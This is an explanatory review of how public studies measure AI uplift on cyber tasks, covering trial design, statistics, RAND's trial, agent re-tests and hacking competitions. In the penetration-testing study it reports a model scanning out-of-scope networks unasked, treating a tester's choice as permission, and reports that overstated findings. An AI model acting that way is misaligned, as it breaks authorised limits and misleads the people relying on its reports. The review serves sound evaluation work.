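# How much AI helps with cyber tasks: what public studies have measured

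## What uplift means and how it is measured

Uplift is the difference that access to an AI model makes to how often, how fast or how cheaply people complete a task. The term comes up mostly in debates about misuse. Those debates are awkward in cybersecurity because a model that can find a flaw in a program can help both intruders and defenders. Governments, AI companies and universities have run experiments to measure how much AI helps. Some have people work on a practice target, half of them with an AI model and half without, and others test the model working alone.

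AI companies mostly manage risk through what *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) calls "if-then scenarios", in which a test result that points to a certain level of dangerous capability triggers certain protective measures. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers. According to its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the members' cyber rules mostly take effect when a model either significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out an attack from start to finish by itself. The members have not agreed on what "significantly" means.

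The main organisations that use the word "uplift" mean different things by it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes four usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has meant by it the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that doesn't involve people.

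The word "uplift" also implies a gain, but as used here it can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, they call the term a misnomer because some trials find that AI does not help.

### The baseline

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns participants to do the same task either with the AI model or, in the control group, without it. Because the two groups are similar on average, a difference in their results suggests that the AI caused it. The resources available to the control group can affect the result more than the choice of model does.

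A headline could correctly report very different uplift figures for the same model, depending on the control group. In an invented example, 40% of people solve a security puzzle with a new model. If the control group has no help and 5% succeed, the uplift is 35 percentage points. It is 25 points if the control group can use a search engine and 15% succeed, and 15 points if it also has the standard free hacking tools and 25% succeed. If the control group uses last year's model and 36% succeed, the uplift is 4 points.

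*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that control groups usually keep basic internet access. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for that choice. They define harmful uplift as what a model adds beyond conventional tools, so the control group needs search engines, documentation and any other resources such people would normally have. Otherwise the trial underestimates what people can do without AI and so overestimates how much the AI helps. Practice varies, though. Paskov and colleagues heard of control groups that had basic search, non-AI tools, other software, or even human experts to consult.

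When the control group has internet access, some participants may secretly use AI chatbots, which will usually make the measured uplift too small. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where the control group has little access to the drug. Performance bonuses, which trials need so that participants try hard, also increase the temptation to cheat.

Using an older model as the baseline is the most contentious choice. It suits a company that wants to know what one more release would change. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that use but warns of a slippery slope if companies rely on it. If ten successive releases each add 4 points, the total gain is 40 points, but no comparison with the previous release shows more than 4. One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines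 in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of company safety policies found them inconsistent about which one they use. A comparison with last year's model is still useful, but only alongside a comparison with a fixed baseline.

### Success, speed and working alone

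Reports often conflate three quantities. Success uplift means that more people finish the task. Speed uplift means that those who finish do so sooner. Autonomous completion means that the model finishes the task by itself. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes "capability uplift" (more people able to launch sophisticated attacks), "throughput uplift" (more attacks, and faster ones) and the new risks from systems that act alone.

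In the formulas, p(AI) is the share of people with AI who succeed, and p(control) is the share of people without AI who succeed. The average times of those who finish are t(AI) and t(control).

- Difference in success rates = p(AI) − p(control)
- Ratio of success rates = p(AI) ÷ p(control)
- Ratio of times = t(control) ÷ t(AI)

Take an invented trial with 50 people in each group. With AI, 20 succeed, and without it 10 do. The success rates are 40% and 20%, so the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 2. "AI doubled the success rate" and "AI helped one more person in five" describe the same trial. Other outcomes pull the two measures apart:

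| Successes with AI (of 50) | Successes without AI (of 50) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 points | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 points | 2 |
| 45 | 40 | 10 points | 1.125 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 points | undefined |
| 0 | 0 | 0 points | undefined |

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the main measure because it has no units, so it can be used to compare a trial that scores accuracy with one that scores speed. But a ratio means little without the two success rates behind it. In the second row of the table, one extra success among 50 people also counts as a doubling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point about risk in general, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

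When nobody in the control group succeeds, calculating the ratio requires dividing by zero. This happens often with novices, who may have no chance on a hard task unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite in that case and read it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable. This is reasonable in part, since going from no successes to some may matter more than going from 20% to 40%. But a single lucky success in the AI group would also trigger the flag, and a control score of 0 out of 50 does not prove that the true rate is zero, since it is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. The difference in success rates can still be calculated, and a rise from 0% to 12% is 12 points. If nobody in either group succeeds, the task was too hard to measure anything, and a difference of zero is not evidence that AI gives no help.

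Even in the simple invented trial, chance leaves the size of the effect uncertain. With 50 people per group, a measured difference of 20 points is compatible with a true difference of about 2 to 38 points, and with a ratio anywhere from barely above 1 to nearly 4. Standards differ on whether such a result counts as a finding. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends accepting a new causal claim only if the probability of seeing so large a gap by chance alone is below 0.005, and the invented trial fails that test (its figure is about 0.03). Vaccaro and colleagues accept the more usual 0.05 because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry anyone. Their priorities seem right for safety decisions, but they also mean that "no significant uplift" in a small trial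 is weak reassurance.

The ratio of average completion times can understate how much AI speeds people up, because it counts only those who finish, and AI can change who finishes. Suppose ten people finish without AI, in 90 minutes on average. In the AI group, ten people of similar skill finish in 45 minutes, and ten less skilled people, who would have given up without it, finish in 105. The average with AI is 75 minutes and the ratio is 1.2, although AI made the more skilled people twice as fast. The more AI raises the success rate, the more the finishers in the two groups differ. This is a good reason to report success and speed separately, as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) does for a RAND trial conducted for AISI.

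Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, to separate what the model can complete autonomously from how much it helps people. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design. It matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), and gave one person in each pair an AI model. Each participant had eight hours on an identical practice network. Those with AI made more valid findings, and more of them got results on the internal machines, although the highest individual score came from someone without AI. The same model, working alone with the same testing budget, failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, so testing it only on its own would have made it look much less useful than it was.

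People can also lower the model's performance. If people alone succeed 20% of the time, people with AI 40% and the model alone 60%, the uplift ratio is 2, even though the model does better without the people. For this case, Vaccaro and colleagues offer a second ratio, which divides the joint score by the better of the two separate scores. Here it is 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. Anything below 1 means that the combination does worse than the better of the two alone.

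### Four types of task

The same three quantities mean different things depending on the task. Most of the public evidence comes from bounded tasks, which are self-contained and have a fixed start, a fixed goal and an automatic check of success.

The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle whose solution reveals a hidden piece of text called the flag. A beginner's version might be a message in which every letter has been moved three places along the alphabet, and the player moves them back to read the flag. Success is all or nothing and easy to check, because the submitted text must match the flag. The task is easier than real security work in one respect, because the player knows there is something to find.

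A second type of task is to exploit a known vulnerability, a software flaw that is already public and usually has a patch. For example, the maker of a library's catalogue program might have announced two years ago that the staff page opened without a password, and released a fix. The tester sets up a private copy of the unfixed version. Success means producing an exploit, which is code or actions that use the flaw to gain access. A checking program confirms it, for instance by looking for a planted note that only staff should be able to read. Finding a zero-day, a flaw the maker does not yet know about, is a different and generally harder task, and nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a major warning threshold.

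Researchers test multi-stage attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice. In a simulated bakery chain, for example, the attacker might start at a shop's till and have to go through an office computer to reach the server that holds a secret recipe. Because few attempts may get all the way, researchers count the steps completed as well as the full successes. AISI has used one range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and another that simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Attempts on the first range could average 16 steps without any of them completing the attack.

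Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access, information or money, fits the bounded format least well. For example, an office might send its own staff a practice email offering a free coffee voucher and count who clicks. Researchers measure success as the share of recipients who take a particular action, and the result depends on which action they count, since many people who click a link would not go on to type in a password. A 30% click rate is therefore not comparable to a 30% score on puzzles.

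Some tasks have no flag or fixed goal. In the study by Yu and colleagues, participants chose their own lines of attack and wrote reports. The researchers checked the claims against records of what participants had done, which yielded 128 distinct findings across the study, and security experts graded each one from 1 to 8 points. This format is closer to a professional's daily work, but it takes far more effort to score.

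### Agents, token budgets and safeguards

When a model attempts one of these tasks by itself, it works as an agent: software connects it to tools so that it can issue a command, read the result and choose the next command, for hundreds of steps. Both this software and the token budget affect the score. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt, measured in tokens, the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model processes. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks use more tokens. As a rough scale, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task.

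A model's token budget affects how many tasks it can solve, as AISI and the security company Irregular found when they gave recent models much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An average attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60, so a test with a low cap is weak evidence of what an attacker who is willing to pay could do. Irregular proposes measuring this side of uplift by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. For example, if twenty attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, the cost per success is $50.

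AISI limits every model to a low cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Using the same cap keeps results comparable from year to year, though AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. Because scores depend on the cap, two published scores for the same model can differ widely without either being wrong.

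Safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with attacks, create another such gap. Developers often test a model before adding them, to measure the most it can do, and again afterwards, to measure how much the safeguards reduce that. AISI switches them off for some of its hardest tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Safeguards might block the same request from a member of the public. A score with safeguards off is best read as an estimate of what the model could do if they failed completely.

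Trials with people mostly measure a model together with the safeguards it has at the time. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more often after an update, while the team was still preparing its experiment. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a model that seldom interrupted authorised security work, so their result is more informative about skilled help than about the most heavily guarded products.

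### Kinds of evidence

The public evidence comes in several kinds. Controlled trials with people measure uplift directly, but they are slow and expensive. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and three will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Competitions in which some players use AI offer larger numbers and realistic motivation, but no random assignment. Tests of agents on bounded tasks, known vulnerabilities and cyber ranges are easy to repeat with each new model, but they measure what the model can do alone, so researchers have to infer how much it would help people. Experiments on phishing and fraud test how people respond to messages or calls that a model has produced. Knowledge quizzes test whether a model can answer questions about security, but not whether the answers can be used in practice. In red-teaming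 exercises, experts probe a model freely for dangerous abilities, usually with no control group. Forecasting studies collect predictions of how a model would change the cost and frequency of attacks. Records of real use, from AI companies and security firms, show what attackers and defenders do with the models, but seldom what they would have managed without them.

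## Controlled trials with people attacking test systems

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people, half with AI and half without, tried to break into practice systems. AISI wanted to know how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. The first real cases of misuse were already known, but there was little evidence about which attackers benefited from AI.

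### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a final goal. The chains covered network operations, attacks on an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND presented them as capture-the-flag challenges divided into questions, so the researchers could see how far people got and whether they finished. Participants had eight hours.

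The AI group used chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A chatbot can explain a tool or write a script, but the person has to run the tool or script, read the result and decide what to do next. Because the AI group had 78 or 79 people and used five models, the trial is better evidence about 2025 chatbots in general than about any one model.

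Most differences in whole-chain completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial can't show uplift on chains that nearly everyone fails, but the failures put an upper limit on the AI group's true success rate. For example, if 2 of about 80 people with AI had finished a hard chain, a true success rate above about 9% would be unlikely. So a 2025 chatbot and a working day were not enough for most non-experts to finish these chains.

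Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, and perhaps the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them carry out every later step. If so, defenders might face more persistent beginners, and RAND advises companies to prepare for this.

But the weak uplift on later questions could also reflect who reached them. If people need the early answers to reach the later questions, few novices get that far. Those who do so without AI are probably the most able, while the group with AI also includes weaker people whom the chatbot helped through the early questions. Comparing the two groups on the later questions would then make AI look less useful than it was. The weak uplift is therefore poor evidence that chatbots can't help with execution.

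Refusals also held the AI group back. Half of the group encountered them, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. A person using a model without such safeguards might have gained more.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A difference between groups is not statistically significant when chance alone could fairly easily have produced one that large. This doesn't show that the true difference is zero, and in a small trial it could be large.

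If about half of the 157 participants in RAND's trial were novices, each group had about 40 of them. Suppose that 16 of the 40 novices with AI completed the easiest chain (40%), as did 9 of the 40 without it (22.5%). These counts are invented, but the 17.5-point difference is close to the one RAND found. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9 times in 100, so it is not significant by the usual standard of 5 in 100.

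The 95% margin of error shows how much the true difference could vary around the measured one. For two groups of n people with a success rate near p, it is roughly:

- Margin = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 40, the margin is 0.20, or 20 points, so the invented result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 37. A gain of 37 points would mean that more than a third of novices succeeded with AI but would have failed without it. Reporting this result as "AI does not help novices" would therefore be a mistake.

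Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The table lists several group sizes, with the margin for each and the power to detect a true rise of 18 percentage points, from 21% to 39%.

| People in each group | 95% margin near a 30% success rate | Chance of detecting a true 18-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 points | 24% |
| 40 | 20 points | 43% |
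| 80 | 14 points | 72% |
| 160 | 10 points | 95% |
| 640 | 5 points | over 99% |

With 40 people per group, a trial would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a real 18-point effect. Raising that chance to 95% would take 320 novices, about twice as many people as RAND had in the whole trial. For the 5-point difference among technical participants, even an 80% chance would take about 1,300 people in each group, and no published cyber trial is near that size.

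The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it compares two uncertain differences. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, but with 40 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 28 points. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited and note that it fits the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, in which AI helps weaker performers most.

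Small trials can also overstate an effect. With 40 people per group, only a measured difference of about 20 points or more counts as significant. If the true effect is 10 points, the trials that reach significance will be those that overestimated it, often by a factor of two. So a significant result from a small trial is decent evidence that AI helped, but the measured size of the effect is less reliable.

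### Times from finishers only

RAND also compared speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both comparisons leave out everyone who didn't finish.

When AI helps slower people finish, their times can raise the average and make AI look less helpful than it was. This may have happened among RAND's novices, since more of them finished with AI. The average can also make AI look more helpful than it was. Suppose five people without AI finish a task, three in 2 hours and two in 7, for an average of 4 hours. In a matching group with AI, the three quick people still take 2 hours, but the two slower ones follow bad advice and give up. The average for finishers is now 2 hours, so AI appears to have made people twice as fast, although it made nobody faster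 and caused two people to fail.

Random assignment prevents neither error, because it balances the full groups but not the people who finish. A better comparison includes everyone, by reporting the share of each group that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on, and counting the rest as taking longer than the time allowed. In the invented example, three people in each group have finished after 2 hours. After 8 hours, five have finished without AI and three with it, which shows the harm. The ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 in RAND's trial are a reason to study speed further, but they don't establish how much time AI saves.

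### The same challenges with agents

RAND then gave the challenges to newer models that could act on their own. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a Claude model run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people did little more to help than deal with processes that had hung.

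The trial's conclusion still holds for non-experts using 2025 chatbots. But as a guide to what AI access could do for a novice, the trial was already out of date when RAND published it on 28 May 2026, because the re-test shows what models could do in April. The re-test used newer models and ran them as agents, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes, although an attacker would get both together.

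The original trial also makes the re-test more informative by providing a human baseline that few tests of agents can match. RAND had watched dozens of people work on the same challenges for eight hours, and almost none of them completed the harder ones.

However, no novices took part in the re-test. Sperisen and colleagues argue that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, and that chatbots can help people install it. They are probably right that agents make the challenges easier for novices, given how little the researchers contributed. But RAND's staff knew the challenges were solvable and could recognise a hung process, which a beginner might not. Testing the claim directly would require a second trial in which novices use the agents themselves.

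In one run, a model found progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, and used it to save time and money. This run's time and cost therefore understate what a fresh attack would have taken. The result also suggests that if a system's owners only partly clean up after a break-in, a second attack may be cheaper.

The targets also had no defenders watching for the intrusion or trying to stop it, and AI may be helping defenders too. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such challenges may be close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. They want future tests to include active defenders, though such tests are much harder and more expensive to build, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

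### Experienced testers with an agent

The penetration-testing study by Yu and colleagues comes closer to a trial of people with agents, although its participants were not novices. Of the 20 people in each group, 13 had at least sustained experience of testing independently. The researchers matched participants in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to get AI. The AI group used Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The control group had the same attack computer with the usual tools, but no language model.

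The practice network had an outer zone that anyone could reach from outside and three internal networks behind a firewall. Participants knew only one starting address and which parts of the network they were allowed to test. Each participant's score was the sum of the severity points for their valid findings.

| Measure | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
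| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| People with a finding on an internal machine | 13 | 3 | none |
| People who went outside the permitted area | 15 | 2 | – |
| Actions outside the permitted area | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would come up about once in 2,500 studies. The medians, 56.5 with AI and 13 without, are further apart than the averages because a few very strong people, including the study's top scorer, pulled up the control group's average.

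Participants with AI also had findings on more machines or services, averaging 5.70 against 2.55 without it. Most of this difference came from getting into the internal networks, which 65% of the AI group did, compared with 15% of the control group. If the two groups are treated as independent, the margin of error on this 50-point difference is about 26 points. Even the low end of that range is a large effect, which is why a study with only 20 people per group could detect it.

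Among those who got inside, people with AI covered 7.77 machines or services on average, and people without it covered 8.00. The three who got in unaided were probably among the best testers in the study, while the thirteen with AI were a more mixed group, so the similar averages don't show that AI stops helping once someone is in. Comparing only the people who finish has the same problem.

A good part of the gain may also depend on this particular network. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 went in through the same web application, so the 65% might have been a good deal lower on a network without that weak application. People using the same model tend to try the same things. Two people in the control group got in through a network gateway, which nobody with AI managed to do. The AI group made 58 distinct findings that the control group missed, and the control group made 16 that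 the AI group missed, including 11 in the two most severe categories.

Working alone, the agent scored higher and had more findings than the average person with AI, but it didn't get as deep, since it kept working on one application in the outer zone and never got any further. Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people and models can get deeper together than either can separately. That may be true, but the evidence is a single run of the agent. Even if the agent alone could get inside as often as the assisted testers did, a single run would fail to get inside 35% of the time.

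The records of how people worked provide better evidence of the human contribution. The 20 testers with AI stepped in 1,131 times, or about once every eight or nine minutes each, and nearly half of those times they told the model what to do next. One tester moved the model off the application where the lone agent had got stuck, and it found a way inside. In another case, the model reported that it had run out of options, but the tester asked it to look more widely and it got into the internal networks. A different tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

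People went outside the permitted area much more often with AI. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-bounds actions, but even excluding them and their partners, 11 of 16 people with AI went out of bounds, compared with 2 of 16 without AI. In some cases, the model found a neighbouring network and began testing it unasked. In another, it listed an out-of-bounds target among several options and treated the tester's choice as permission. These actions don't reduce the uplift for criminals, who have no permitted area, but they can lead a professional to break into the systems of someone who never agreed to be tested.

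Reviewers also had more to check from the AI group, which claimed 411 findings to the control group's 139. They rejected about 26% of the AI group's findings and, going by the published averages, about 19% of the control group's. Some reports described a suspected flaw as a successful takeover, or attached a real result to the wrong machine. The model cost about 5% of what the researchers paid the participants.

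### Reverse engineering

Attackers and defenders often need to understand a program when they don't have its source code. They can do this by reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from the compiled version that the computer runs. Reverse engineering is only one part of an attack, but it can take a skilled person hours.

In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts took apart two small programs, a server and an encrypted file manager. Each person had AI help with one program, chosen at random, and worked on the other without it. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could ask the models to summarise a piece of code, suggest names for its parts or look for flaws, but couldn't run the programs.

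Having each person work both with and without AI largely cancels out the differences between people, which can be large. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), individual professionals testing the same network found anywhere from 3 to 13 valid flaws. Basque and colleagues lost some of the benefit of this design by analysing the results with and without AI as if they came from separate groups. Random assignment still makes their evidence stronger than that from live contests such as the one in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), where researchers did not randomly assign who used AI.

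The main measure was the "understanding rate", a score of up to 8 points for the participant's written explanation, divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged about 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded averages. This increase was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Experts gained little, and their gain was not statistically significant.

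The measure includes everyone who made a serious attempt, so it avoids comparing only finishers, but it mixes success with speed. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes and stops has a higher rate (0.10 points per minute) than someone who earns all 8 points in 100 minutes (0.08), though an attacker would usually prefer the second result. With only 24 novices, the doubling may well be an overestimate.

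AI also misled some participants. Three reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the model had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the code in question. People who used the flaw-finding feature more tended to understand the program less, but this is only a correlation, and people who were already confused may have been more likely to try the feature. Experts with AI worked through several standard algorithms much faster but spent far longer on two pieces of code specific to the program, which may be why their overall rate hardly changed.

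The paper's claim that novices with AI matched experts is based on a test that found no significant difference between the two groups. That result doesn't show that the groups performed equally, because with a couple of dozen people in each, the test could easily have missed a real gap.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, handles the problem better. The researchers ran nine models alone on the same two programs, five times each, and compared them with the ten people who had the highest understanding rates on each program. They used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data can rule out that the model is worse by more than a stated amount, here one point out of seven. On the file manager, a group of three leading commercial models averaged 5.07 points against 5.50 for the top people. Allowing for chance,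 the models could have been up to 0.92 points behind, so they passed. On the server, they averaged 5.20 against 6.70 and could have been up to 2.21 points behind, so they failed.

Individually, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 passed on both programs. They needed about 11 minutes for each, while the top people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager, so the models were about seven and four times faster. Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the commercial group's result, scoring only 2.2 and 3.2 points. It was also one of the five chatbots in RAND's trial, so its scores give some idea of how far the leading models had advanced since that trial.

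Doria and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 94.5% of a sample. The two programs were small, with 26 functions each. The best models read large amounts of code at once and rarely went back to it, which gets harder as programs grow. The comparison is therefore evidence that models can match good analysts on small programs, but weaker evidence about how they would do on a large commercial product.

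### Trials on the defending side

There are fewer controlled trials of AI help for defenders, and they use different tasks. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 58 people. Of these, 34 sorted phishing emails from genuine ones and 24 looked for signs of intrusion in network data. With AI, people wrongly flagged fewer genuine emails and missed fewer intrusions. Participants who had first worked with AI also did better when they later worked alone, which suggests they had learned from it.

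*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant repairs two flawed programs with AI and two without, and has to find each flaw before repairing it. Participants can run one set of tests as often as they like, but a hidden set runs only when they submit. The hidden tests guard against repairs that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place, which is a particular concern when a model can keep trying until the tests pass.

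These results can't be compared directly with the attack trials to see whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Sorting emails and breaking into a network have different measures of success, and the studies also differ in their participants, models and control groups. A fair comparison would need attackers and defenders working on the same system, with AI access randomly assigned on both sides.

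## Competitions in which some players use AI

Unlike the trials, live hacking competitions have hundreds or thousands of players, genuine time pressure, and new challenges whose solutions can't have been in any model's training data. But players choose whether to use AI, so those who use it may differ in skill and commitment from those who don't.

### A 24-hour university event

Researchers at IBM and William & Mary, an American university, held a 24-hour competition on campus with 95 players and 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* covers the 41 players who joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a competition. The researchers gave all 41 a chat assistant with a choice of Claude models and collected 2,299 chat messages from 38 of them.

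Everyone in the study had the assistant, so without a control group it can't measure how much the assistant helped. Players who reported high expertise in both security and AI scored highest. Among those who knew little about security but had experience with AI, 91% solved several challenges. Of those with neither kind of expertise, 85% solved at most one.

The researchers suggest that skill with AI partly made up for missing security knowledge. But they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had also practised this kind of puzzle. The groups were also small, with only 22 of the 41 participants having low security expertise.

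In the chat logs, experienced AI users succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a known outcome, and inexperienced ones in 27%. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the model to solve it. This often left out context that only the player had, such as error messages, earlier results or a hunch about where the weakness lay. One high-scoring team told the model that the server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Weaker players often gave the model little information and then followed its wrong suggestions.

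Players rarely stopped to judge the model's advice. They typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Some of the lowest-scoring teams submitted the same challenge to the model repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. One complete beginner did well by asking the model to explain things and using the explanations in later requests.

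The researchers also ran four agent programs with three Claude models each. The best combination, a commercial agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time. The run cost $96.32, and its score would have placed second among the human teams. The players could use the same model through the chat assistant, which supports the researchers' view that people's prompts were the bottleneck. However, the agent could also run its own tools, so better prompting may explain only part of its lead.

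The second-place score was also the best of 12 results, which ranged from 300 to 4,900 points. Each configuration had up to three attempts at each challenge. The same commercial agent scored 1,100 points with the weakest model. A team that had to choose one configuration in advance could have done much worse.

The agent's developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. Together they solved two more, which brought the total to 5,700 points, more than any human team scored. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a display on a machine without one. A person then told it to study the code instead. This shows that an agent may need only a little help, although these helpers knew the agent well and had extra time.

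### Hack The Box's comparison

Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges in November 2025, in which AI-assisted teams competed alongside human-only ones. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* advises security executives to train their staff to work with AI, and the company sells such training. Nobody assigned teams to use AI or go without, and Hack The Box describes no check that the human-only teams avoided chatbots, although it calls the event a "controlled comparison".

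The company's published team counts differ because they refer to different stages of participation:

| Stage | AI-assisted teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 87 | 441 |

The measured advantage of using AI depends on which teams are counted. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and those without solved 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Among all teams that attempted a challenge, Hack The Box reports a ratio of 3.2.

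The 3.2 also depends on how the company averages. It calculates a ratio for each challenge and then takes the mean, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. If 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solve a hard one, the ratios are 2 and 8. Their mean is 5, although the average AI team solved only about twice as many challenges as the average human team.

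Hack The Box also compared the teams by skill level:

| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates (AI ÷ human-only) | Ratio of speeds (AI ÷ human-only) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Among stronger teams, the AI teams' lead in solve rates was smaller but their lead in speed was larger. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. If the company ranked each group separately, the top 5% of AI teams consisted of only about six teams.

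Self-selection, meaning that different kinds of teams chose to use AI, could produce much of the gap in solve rates. Teams had to connect an agent to the competition, which probably appealed more to committed players. Imagine 1,000 teams and an AI that makes no difference at all. The 200 strong teams solve 40% of the challenges each, and the 800 casual teams solve 5%. If 60 strong teams and 40 casual ones choose AI, the results look like this:

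| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate | Human-only teams' solve rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 10.4% | 2.5 |
| Top 25% of each group | 40% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Top 5% of each group | 40% | 40% | 1 |

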